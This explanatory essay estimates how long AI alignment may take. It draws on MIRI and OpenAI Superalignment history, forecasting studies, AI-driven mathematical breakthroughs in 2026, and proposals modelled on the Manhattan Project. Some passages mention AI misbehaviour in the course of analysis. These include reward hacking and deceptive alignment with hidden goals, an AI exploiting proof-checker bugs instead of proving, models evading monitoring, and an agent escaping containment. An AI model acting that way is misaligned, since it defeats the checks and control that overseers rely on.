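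Jacob Steinhardt, who took part in the conversation, was less convinced. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development safety could be added. If it had to be included from the start, the least technical work would be needed, but persuading developers to use it would take much more effort. In his view, the amount of research alignment needs depends partly on how many developers can be persuaded.

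In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out six research topics, including how an agent should reason about mathematical statements it can't yet prove and how it can learn what to value. They compared the work to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves, which gave programmers an ideal for their shortcuts to approximate, though it wasn't a practical chess program. They chose questions that people could make progress on immediately and could not safely leave to AI systems, and left out most of the work that would need a design for an actual superhuman AI. They considered the topics useful whether such an AI was ten years away or a hundred.

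That agenda is hard to score because it listed problems rather than setting a schedule. It did lead to results, including logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements that MIRI researchers published in 2016. Work in the same tradition continued after 2020.

In December 2020, MIRI announced the failure of a different programme, which it had started in 2017 and kept mostly secret. MIRI had been looking for new foundations for AI that developers could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that produces modern AI systems. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They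 stopped partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive, so a group that expected AGI later might have carried on.

MIRI's forecasts of its own staff and spending were much better. MIRI (2019) reports that the organization planned in 2017 to hire about ten researchers in two years and had grown by eight, with a ninth due to start in February. It expected to spend $6.4 million to $7.4 million in 2020, with a best guess of $6.8 million, and spent slightly more than $7.4 million, largely because of the pandemic. Hiring was therefore within about 20% of the plan and spending within about 10% of the best guess, but the research those people were hired to do did not work out. A year before the announcement, MIRI still felt it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results.

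By January 2024, MIRI had given up on the field solving alignment in time, as well as on doing so itself. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027, though OpenAI acknowledged that success was not guaranteed. It planned to try to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on the rest of the problem using large amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

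The journalist Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, the team never received anything close to that share. One of them said nobody had defined the promise. It could have meant 20% of the July 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or 5% a year, which is a quarter as much computing. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all of the promised computing in the last.

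The team instead got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget. Kahn reports that executives routinely refused when the team asked for extra capacity between budgets. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

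The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months into its planned 48, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a new approach to safety with more emphasis on testing the models the company was then developing.

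Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the main claim.

The July 2027 deadline is about seven months away. Nobody has met the goal so far, as Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist both acknowledged in 2026. Missing the deadline wouldn't show that four years was too short for a team with the promised resources, because such a team existed for only a few months, if at all. If somebody does solve the problem by then, the estimate will have been right about the date, but different people will have done the work with a different amount of computing power.

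The team's 25 people would supply 100 researcher-years over four years, but by Dearnaley's count the field had already put in at least 3,600 without solving alignment. Unless the team grew enormously, the plan could work only if AI systems did nearly all the remaining labour, so the four-year estimate was mostly a forecast about automated research.

An outside observer in 2023 should also have allowed for the chance that OpenAI wouldn't provide the resources it had promised. Suppose the plan had a 40% chance of working with those resources and a 5% chance without them, and that OpenAI was equally likely to provide them or not. The overall chance would then be 22.5% rather than 40%.

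### What studies of predictions have found

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Predictions by experts looked much like those by non-experts, and both looked like the older predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research on expert judgement, which shows that people become good at judging things when they get quick and frequent feedback. Anyone who predicts AI decades ahead, or estimates when alignment will be finished, gets almost none.

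Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, reviewed past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016 and came to a milder conclusion. He found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate how extreme the predictions were. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. If he is right, overconfidence about AI was mostly confined to one period and a fairly small group of people, rather than repeated by experts for 70 years.

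In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's tendency to predict that their own project will go roughly to plan, even when they know that similar projects have usually run late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. Even when asked how long it would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they answered 49 days on average. The researchers also found that people did not underestimate how long others would take.

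Kahneman's own example shows how an expert can have the right information and not use it. He was part of a group writing a school course on decision-making, whose members privately guessed that they needed another one and a half to two and a half years. The course took eight more years. After they guessed, Kahneman asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, but his own guess a few minutes earlier had been in the same range as everyone else's.

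Alignment researchers could make the same correction if they had a set of comparable projects, but they would first have to agree on which projects are comparable. That choice can easily change the estimate by decades, as we can see from how long famous mathematical problems have stayed open.

### Errors in the other direction

Wilbur Wright is the standard example of someone who was too pessimistic about his own work. In 1908 he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

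Wilbur Wright had good reason to be discouraged, because the brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes, which gave them reliable figures to design from. Wright had based his forecast on how they were working that summer, and he couldn't allow for a tool they had not built yet. Alignment researchers who feel stuck could be wrong in the same way. But many people who felt stuck in 1901 really were decades from solving their problem, and nobody repeats their forecasts.

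Recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Steinhardt, by then a professor of statistics, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13% in June 2022, and the actual score was 50%. By early 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky had given at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

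Something similar has happened within alignment. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda covered how to build agents that learn what people value. Language models have since learned much of this from text, as Dearnaley points out. Almost none of that progress came from work on the agenda. Someone who estimated in 2014 how many researcher-years it would take for an AI to understand human values would probably have guessed far too many.

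### How far the record can be used

We have no reason to choose any one of these cases as the basis for correcting new estimates, and they would give very different results. The thesis students took 1.6 times as long as they expected, and the chess prediction was too short by a factor of 3.9. Applied to the eight years that Wentworth privately expected his programme to take, those factors would give 13 years and 31 years. Wright's guess, which was too long, would give a few months.

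The sample is also small and badly selected. People remember the chess prediction and Wright's remark because they were so wrong, and tend to forget forecasts that were about right. Most of the cases concern building AI rather than aligning it. Of the alignment plans, the institute's early one and Superalignment never had the resources they called for, and MIRI's 2014 agenda had no finishing date. The programme MIRI began in 2017 is therefore the clearest case of an alignment group that got roughly the people and money it planned for and still didn't get the result. One case can't show how hard the problem is, particularly when the people who ran the programme don't know why it failed.

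The record better supports some modest adjustments. When a research group gives a schedule for its own work, an outsider should treat it as close to the best case, because both controlled studies and famous anecdotes show that people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. Anyone using a plan that depends on promised resources should discount it for the chance that they don't arrive. A range of possible dates for solving alignment should be wide at both ends, since neither Simon's confidence nor Wright's discouragement was a good guide to how much work was left.

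## How long do hard open problems usually take?

A forecaster who doubts a research group's own schedule can look at how long similar problems took other people. Those problems are a reference class, and the share solved within a given time is the base rate. The curriculum expert in Kahneman's story knew the base rate for groups like his own. A forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts it for anything unusual about the new case.

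Alignment has no obvious reference class. People have compared it to open problems in mathematics, big engineering projects and computer security, which have progressed at very different speeds.

### Conjectures listed on Wikipedia

Mathematics has unusually clear records, because we usually know when a conjecture was proposed and, if it is no longer open, when it was proved or refuted. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports a study of these dates by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 the group recorded the dates for conjectures it found on Wikipedia, and in 2020 it marked those whose status had changed.

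Averaging only the solved conjectures would give too short a time, because it leaves out the slowest cases. To include the unsolved ones, AI Impacts used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts an unsolved conjecture as open for as many years as it has existed, then drops it from the calculation.

Suppose there are ten conjectures. Mathematicians solve one 20 years after it was posed, so 90% stay open longer than that. Three others are still open but only 40 years old, so they are left out of the calculation after that age. Mathematicians then solve one of the remaining six 60 years after it was posed. The other five-sixths stay open longer, so the estimated share still open after 60 years is 90% × 5/6, or 75%. This estimate is fair as long as newer conjectures are about as hard as older ones.

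The real data closely fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. Half of the conjectures that people remember are therefore still open roughly a century after somebody proposed them. With the rounded figure:

chance of a solution within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/100)

This gives about 3% for 5 years, 7% for 10 years and 19% for 30 years. The unrounded half-life gives 3%, 6% and 16%.

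On an exponential curve, earlier work doesn't affect the chance of a solution, so a conjecture that has been open for 25 years is as likely to be solved in the next ten as a new one. If alignment followed the same curve, it would have a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2036, regardless of what researchers have learned since 2001. Anyone who agrees with Dearnaley that the field is 10% to 20% done would reject the idea that earlier work makes no difference.

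The study's most serious bias is that people mainly remember hard conjectures. A question that a graduate student settles in six months rarely gets a name or a Wikipedia page, so the half-life is probably far too long for open questions in general. Bergal also mentions two biases that probably shorten it. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and they remember recent solutions better. The bias towards hard problems matters less for alignment, because alignment has itself been open for 25 years and easy problems seldom last that long.

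The possibility that alignment is several problems matters more. If it requires solving three independent problems, each as hard as those in the study, the chance of doing so within 30 years is 0.7%. If solving any one of the three would be enough, the chance is 46%.

### How AI changed the rate in 2026

Human mathematicians settled the conjectures in the study. AI systems started to solve open problems in large numbers only in 2026, beginning with fairly obscure ones. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although in some cases someone had only found or confirmed an older proof. In January 2026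 two AI enthusiasts used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. In May a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of the 353 problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars per problem. By August the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

Much more famous problems fell over the following months:

| Problem | Open since | Settled in 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
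| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 20 May | False |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 19 July | False |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November | True |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | 1957, in an earlier form | 24 November | False |
| Strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming | 1979 | 24 November | It exists |

Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved this unit distance conjecture with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

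The Jacobian conjecture concerns when a formula's inputs can be recovered from its outputs. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found by AI, a formula that meets the conjecture's condition everywhere but sends three different inputs to the same output. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that by the next morning the result had passed a check in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Alpöge later worked with Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how the prime numbers are distributed.

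Huiberts calls the last pair the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Linear programming means finding the best plan when every limit is a linear inequality. The limits enclose a many-sided shape, and the standard simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short path along the edges connects any two corners. OpenAI refuted it and found an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data.

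Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes two public online collaborations he ran among mathematicians, one on the Hirsch problem in 2010 and one on Erdős and Rado's sunflower conjecture in 2015 and 2016. Neither project solved its problem. OpenAI later released solutions to both problems on the same day.

A list of successes can exaggerate how fast the rate has changed, because it leaves out the problems that AI tried and failed to solve. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Terence Tao described the early results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". A list drawn up in advance is fairer. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize problems. With a half-life of 100 years, about one of the seven should have been solved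 in the first 25 years, and one was. Then in 2026 the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which OpenAI solved in September, and the Riemann hypothesis were solved within three months of each other, out of the six problems that remained. At the old rate, the chance of two or more solutions in a single year was about 1 in 1,400.

Forecasters had not expected this either. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

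OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad release of results on 6 October, and OpenAI also supplied a count of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions. The full solutions make up about 6% of the problems attempted. If open problems have a half-life of 100 years, mathematicians would need almost nine years to solve the same share. The computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

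The rate at which humans used to solve problems like these no longer applies. But replacing the 100-year half-life with a shorter one would be a mistake, because a half-life assumes that a problem has the same chance of being solved every year, whereas a new model is likely to solve a batch of problems soon after it is ready and leave the rest for a stronger model. About 94% of the 4,000 problems still had no full solution after the October attempt. P versus NP is also still open, after thousands of researcher-years of work.

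### Whether alignment can be stated like a conjecture

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and mathematicians confirmed it in about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that exact statement.
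4. Independent checking programs accept the proof.

Computers can do nearly all the work in the last three checks. The first check needs human experts, but number theorists had vetted the statement before anyone had a proof, and it was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.

The first check can't be applied to alignment because the problem has no agreed statement. A theorem would need formal definitions of what developers intend and of what it means to pursue that in situations nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky, Carlsmith and Leike don't agree even in ordinary language on when the problem would count as solved. Writing formal statements takes work in mathematics too. Bloom had to work out what Erdős meant by some of his problems. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original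 ones.

A precise statement can also leave out what people care about. The refutation of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture rules out a fast simplex method only if the method moves strictly from corner to corner. Huiberts writes that real programs don't work like that, and that the smallest shape in OpenAI's construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, so the result has little practical relevance. Similarly, alignment researchers could prove a theorem about an idealised agent and learn little about the models companies are training.

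Some parts of alignment have been stated precisely, and MIRI solved one of them with logical induction. If researchers can state more of the work precisely, AI may solve it as quickly as it has solved Erdős problems. The evidence from mathematics is much less relevant to the parts that no program can check.

### Fusion power and protein structure

The best-known American forecast for fusion power gave different dates for different budgets. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for fusion by magnetic confinement, in which magnets hold hot gas in place until its atoms fuse. The plan projected a demonstration power plant in about 1990 with the largest budget and in about 2005 with a moderate budget, while a programme that stayed at the lowest level might never produce one. Actual spending fell below even the lowest budget during the 1980s, and there is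 still no demonstration plant.

Nobody paid for the plan's faster schedules, so the forecast did not simply fail. Supporters of fusion sometimes cite this as proof that a lack of money caused the delay, but nobody tested the schedules. Staff at the agency that would have spent the money wrote them, and later experience suggests that the schedules were optimistic. In 2006, the members of ITER, an international fusion experiment with a budget of tens of billions of dollars, signed the agreement to build it and expected it to start operating in 2016. Its managers now expect research to start in 2034.

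Alignment forecasts would be easier to judge if more of them gave a date for each level of funding, as the 1976 fusion plan did. A single date mixes a claim about the problem with a guess about how much other people will spend. Fusion is also slow because testing an idea at full scale can require a machine that takes a decade or more to build. That delay may not apply to alignment, since researchers can run many experiments on existing models in days.

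Scientists solved the problem of predicting protein structure quickly once they had the right tool. Biologists had known since the 1960s that a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its three-dimensional shape, but they couldn't reliably predict the shape from the sequence. Starting in 1994, research groups competed every two years to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. In the hardest category, the best group scored around 40 out of 100 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020.

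Anyone who had estimated the time left to solve protein structure prediction from the progress up to 2016 would have been wrong by decades. But AlphaFold also depended on slow work, since DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. The CASP contest also helped, because everyone could see every two years how good each method was.

Quanta Magazine describes a smaller problem whose answer could be checked even faster. In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov proposed a method for finding the lowest point of a function, but he couldn't prove that it always settles there. The question stayed open for 42 years. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA, who had already tried the problem a few times, tried it with ChatGPT. The model repeatedly produced wrong proofs with some useful steps, and Ryu saved the correct parts and fed them back. He proved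 a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

Ryu could tell within minutes whether a step was right, so wrong answers wasted very little of his time. But an alignment researcher who asks a model for a way to detect hidden goals may not find out for years whether the method works.

### Computer security

Unlike a proved theorem, a secure computer system may not stay secure, because attackers look for ways around each new defence. For many years they broke into programs by sending more data than the programs had room for, so that the excess overwrote nearby memory with the attackers' own instructions. In the early 2000s chip makers and operating system developers added a way to mark memory as data only, so that the computer would refuse to run those instructions. Attackers learned to string together fragments of the program's own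 code instead.

Security work has no finish date. Defenders can say that no known attack succeeds, but a new technique may reopen a problem they thought was closed. If a misaligned AI searches for weaknesses in its training and monitoring, people will likewise need to keep working on alignment for as long as models keep improving. The comparison fits containing a misaligned AI better than aligning one, because AI developers have a great deal of influence over what their models try to do, while a company can't choose who attacks its network. If developers succeed in aligning a model, it won't try to get around them.

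Even proof checking became a security problem in 2026. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Breitner recalls that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's core checker over many years. Then AI models became good at finding them, and some users began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof they had asked for. Breitner hasn't seen an AI do this without being told to try, but a checker that was good enough for honest mathematicians no longer seemed good enough, so he wrote a new one with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

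Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. It is the main exception to the rule that security work never ends, because a correct proof rules out every attack that would violate the property, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It can take a lot of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has only about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers finished the main proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work. About nine of those went into tools and methods that others could reuse.

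The seL4 proof covers everything its specification says the system should do. A proof of a single property guarantees much less. Suppose somebody proves that a program can't crash with a memory error as long as its inputs stay below a set size. The program could still crash on longer inputs, or send a password to the wrong person. Proofs about software also rely on assumptions about the hardware. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, steal data through side effects of the way processors save time, and a proof that treats the processor as ideal doesn't rule them out.

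The specification may be wrong too. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* notes that Lean can't tell whether a specification captures what its writer meant, and compares this to an AI that follows an instruction literally but misses its intent. This problem is manageable for most software, because people can write down what a memory error is. Formal verification can therefore help secure the computers that hold an AI model and the software that monitors it. It can't yet show that the model has the right goals, because nobody has written those down in a form a proof could use.

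### Which past problems does alignment resemble?

Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, argued about this in a written exchange in December 2022. Alfour compared alignment to psychology, sociology and philosophy. He thought people are bad at breaking big abstract concepts into smaller ones they can study, unless they have plenty of quantitative feedback. He also thought they are bad at creating that feedback and at agreeing on what the concepts mean. He counted "intelligence" and "alignment" among these concepts. He thought funders would therefore struggle to tell good work from bad, so he doubted that more money would help much.

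Christiano replied that most plausible approaches to alignment have much better feedback than that. If a method depends on understanding what happens inside a model, researchers can test whether they understand models that are not yet dangerous. If it depends on a model being unable to tell a test from real use, they can measure whether the model can tell. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its developers didn't want, in the laboratory. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to serve hidden goals, but he gave better than even odds that they could study it in the laboratory too if it turns out to be a real problem.

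Alfour answered that laboratory results might not hold in the real world. Once a model works there, it may start to store information in new ways, such as in notes on the internet, where tools that examine only the model won't find it. Christiano asked why such a change should arrive at about the same time as the danger. He argued that if changes like this happen often, researchers can study the early ones. Alfour thought they might come somewhat before the danger, but not early enough to leave time for the research.

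By the end, Alfour and Christiano agreed on what their main disagreement was. Alfour expected an aligned model, its tools and its surroundings to form a larger system that pursues something nobody intended. Christiano accepted that his favoured methods would not help much with that, but he thought it was mostly a problem for future AI systems to solve. He argued that those systems would reason about it better than people do, so people should prioritise aligning the first ones.

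Their disagreement is hard to turn into a number of years. Researchers in the fields Alfour named rarely settle a large question in a way that everyone accepts, so there are no completion dates to average. Christiano didn't offer a different set of past problems. His description fits protein structure prediction in some respects, since researchers there could reliably compare methods long before any method worked well. But their test measured what they wanted to predict, while the results of an experiment on a harmless model may not hold for a dangerous one.

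Events since 2022 partly support both Christiano and Alfour. Researchers now experiment on models they have trained to misbehave, which is close to what Christiano had in mind. But OpenAI is finding it harder to monitor its models' written reasoning, which fits Alfour's warning that researchers would lose tools as models changed.

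## Could a programme like the Manhattan Project or Apollo do the work?

The US government spent heavily on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and on Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. Each reached its goal in under a decade. People who think alignment research is going too slowly often ask for a similar programme. Whether it would work depends on how far the first two succeeded because of their funding, and how far because of what scientists already knew.

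### What the two programmes cost

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, guessed the bomb would cost $400 million. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, reports that the project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. About 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, received about 4%.

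Stine (2009) compared the two programmes for the Congressional Research Service in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Adjusted for inflation, Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project, but it also lasted much longer. Each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
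| Period of spending | 1942 to 1946 | 1960 to 1973 |
| First success | Bomb test, July 1945 | Moon landing, July 1969 |
| Early cost estimate | $400 million | about $20 billion |
| Actual cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 to $25.8 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Peak workforce | about 125,000 | about 433,000 |

The higher cost for Apollo comes from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which adds buildings, salaries and overheads. The workforce figure comes from Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. It covers all of NASA's work at the time and includes 390,000 people in private industry.

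Apollo's final cost was close to NASA's first estimate, which American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts at about $20 billion. Bush's guess for the Manhattan Project was too low by a factor of five, although he made it two weeks after physicists in Chicago had produced the first nuclear chain reaction. Stine cites an even earlier estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The people who knew less at the start made the worse estimate, though two cases can't establish a rule.

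Both programmes used far more labour than alignment research has. At its peak, the Manhattan Project used more labour in three months than alignment has received since 2001, even by Dearnaley's highest count of 27,000 researcher-years. But most of the project's workers built and ran factories, and most of the millions of researcher-years Dearnaley counts for rocketry went into engineering. Los Alamos is a fairer comparison. It accounted for 4% of the project's $22 billion cost, or about $900 million (both in 2008 dollars). University laboratories also did some of the science, so total research spending was higher, but it was still a small part of the project's cost.

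### What people knew at the start

A reader of Chris van Merwijk's 2022 forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* replied with a simplified account of what physicists knew in 1942. They lacked two numbers, the critical mass (how much uranium-235 a bomb needs) and the rate at which a plant could separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Dividing the first by the second gives the time required. Early guesses at the critical mass differed by a factor of ten, so the work might have taken one year or ten. A better figure let physicists calculate that electromagnetic separation, which they already understood, would take about three years. They trusted the design of the uranium bomb enough that nobody tested one before the attack on Hiroshima.

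A few years earlier the same money would have bought much less. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split some of the atoms without realising it, but nobody identified fission until the end of 1938. A government that wanted an atomic bomb in 1935 could have paid for more physics experiments, which might have revealed fission sooner, but it could not have ordered a factory. Wellerstein writes that even after the discovery, the first American committee on uranium got little done for several years, until encouraging calculations arrived from Britain.

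Apollo started from rockets that already flew. NASA had considered a crewed Moon landing in 1959 and begun concept studies in 1960, so it could answer quickly when President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. NASA's leaders thought the task was huge but within reach of existing technology. They did not choose a landing method until July 1962, when they decided that a small craft would go down to the surface while another waited in orbit. But they knew what a successful landing would look like, and they could test most of the steps separately on earlier flights.

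Alignment has no agreed plan of this kind, or even an agreed end point. Nobody can name two missing numbers that would let researchers schedule the remaining work.

### Proposals for an alignment project

Several people have nevertheless proposed large projects, and they would spend the money on quite different things.

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond proposes requiring the leading AI companies to disclose their plans to the US government in confidence and work together on alignment. They would carry out their riskiest training runs in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. The government would also train models for its own use and let outside researchers study large models.

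Hammond thinks several billion dollars would be enough to train models well beyond what companies would find profitable, which would show people what such models can do years before anyone sells them. Researchers could also deliberately train models to misbehave. He accepts that the project might produce a superintelligence by accident, but he would rather find that out under controlled conditions. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, Hammond writes, either everyone is dead anyway or the project will provide solid grounds for shutting down AI development. The project would mostly produce evidence about how hard alignment is, and it might also lead to a solution, though he doesn't promise one.

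In an essay for Salon the same month, a sociologist at the University of Chicago called for an international "San Francisco Project" that would work only on safety. It could be a single isolated facility, a set of grants to university laboratories, or a series of prizes, including one of perhaps a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment. Judges would struggle to award that prize, because no program can check an alignment method the way Lean checks a mathematical proof.

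*Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes hiring hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers and giving them as much computing power as the top AI companies have. The institute would also pay enough to hire away the people who make those companies' models more capable, which might slow AI development. With 1,000 researchers, it would supply 10,000 researcher-years in a decade, about equal to Dearnaley's middle estimate for all alignment work so far.

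### Projects to build AGI

When American officials talk about a Manhattan Project for AI, they usually mean a national effort to build AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives two examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

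In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be worth about $122 billion a year today, and that the peak share spent on all of NASA during Apollo would be worth about $244 billion. They thought that with that much money and the country's AI chips in one place, the United States could train a model using 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 did by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend.

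These figures are estimates of the cost of computing power, though people sometimes use them when discussing alignment. Nobody has shown that alignment needs $122 billion a year or could use it. A project of this kind would probably make alignment harder to finish in time, because it would make very capable AI arrive sooner.

Some supporters of a national AGI project want it to include safety work. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, with safety and security research as one of its seven aims. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, goes further and wants the project to keep measuring how hard alignment is, so that its leaders can stop if the research falls behind.

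A project that begins with safety as its goal could also become a race to build AGI. Wellerstein describes a similar change in the Manhattan Project. The United States started it out of fear of a German bomb and originally meant the weapon as a deterrent. Germany never made a serious attempt to build one, but most of those involved in the project came to assume that they would use the bomb, and the target became Japan. Wellerstein partly blames secrecy, which kept Congress from asking questions and hid the rising cost, but failed to keep out Soviet spies.

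He thinks only a danger comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb could justify another such project. Anyone who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone will reply that it is such a danger. His criticism is therefore more relevant to how to run a large alignment project than to whether to have one. Secrecy would be especially harmful in alignment, because researchers who can't easily test their own methods need outsiders to look for mistakes.

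### What governments and donors have paid for

No government has funded alignment on anything like the scale of these proposals. The UK's Alignment Project started in 2025 with £15 million (UK government, *The Alignment Project*). By February 2026 it had grown to over £27 million for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each, with £5.6 million of the total coming from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The whole fund is less than a thousandth of what Berg and Ho calculate for one peak year of the Manhattan Project. The UK AI Security Institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). Another British agency, ARIA, has a programme that funds work on formal verification for AI (ARIA, *Funded projects*).

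The United States has spent far more on AI, but mostly for other purposes. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, whose 278 projects use AI to speed up scientific research. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's moonshot*, the president's science adviser called the mission the largest mobilisation of federal scientific resources since Apollo. Genesis is not an alignment programme, but in August 2026, after an AI agent had escaped its containment, the chair of a Genesis advisory subcommittee used a Washington Examiner article, *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response*, to ask Congress for at least $3 billion a year for the mission.

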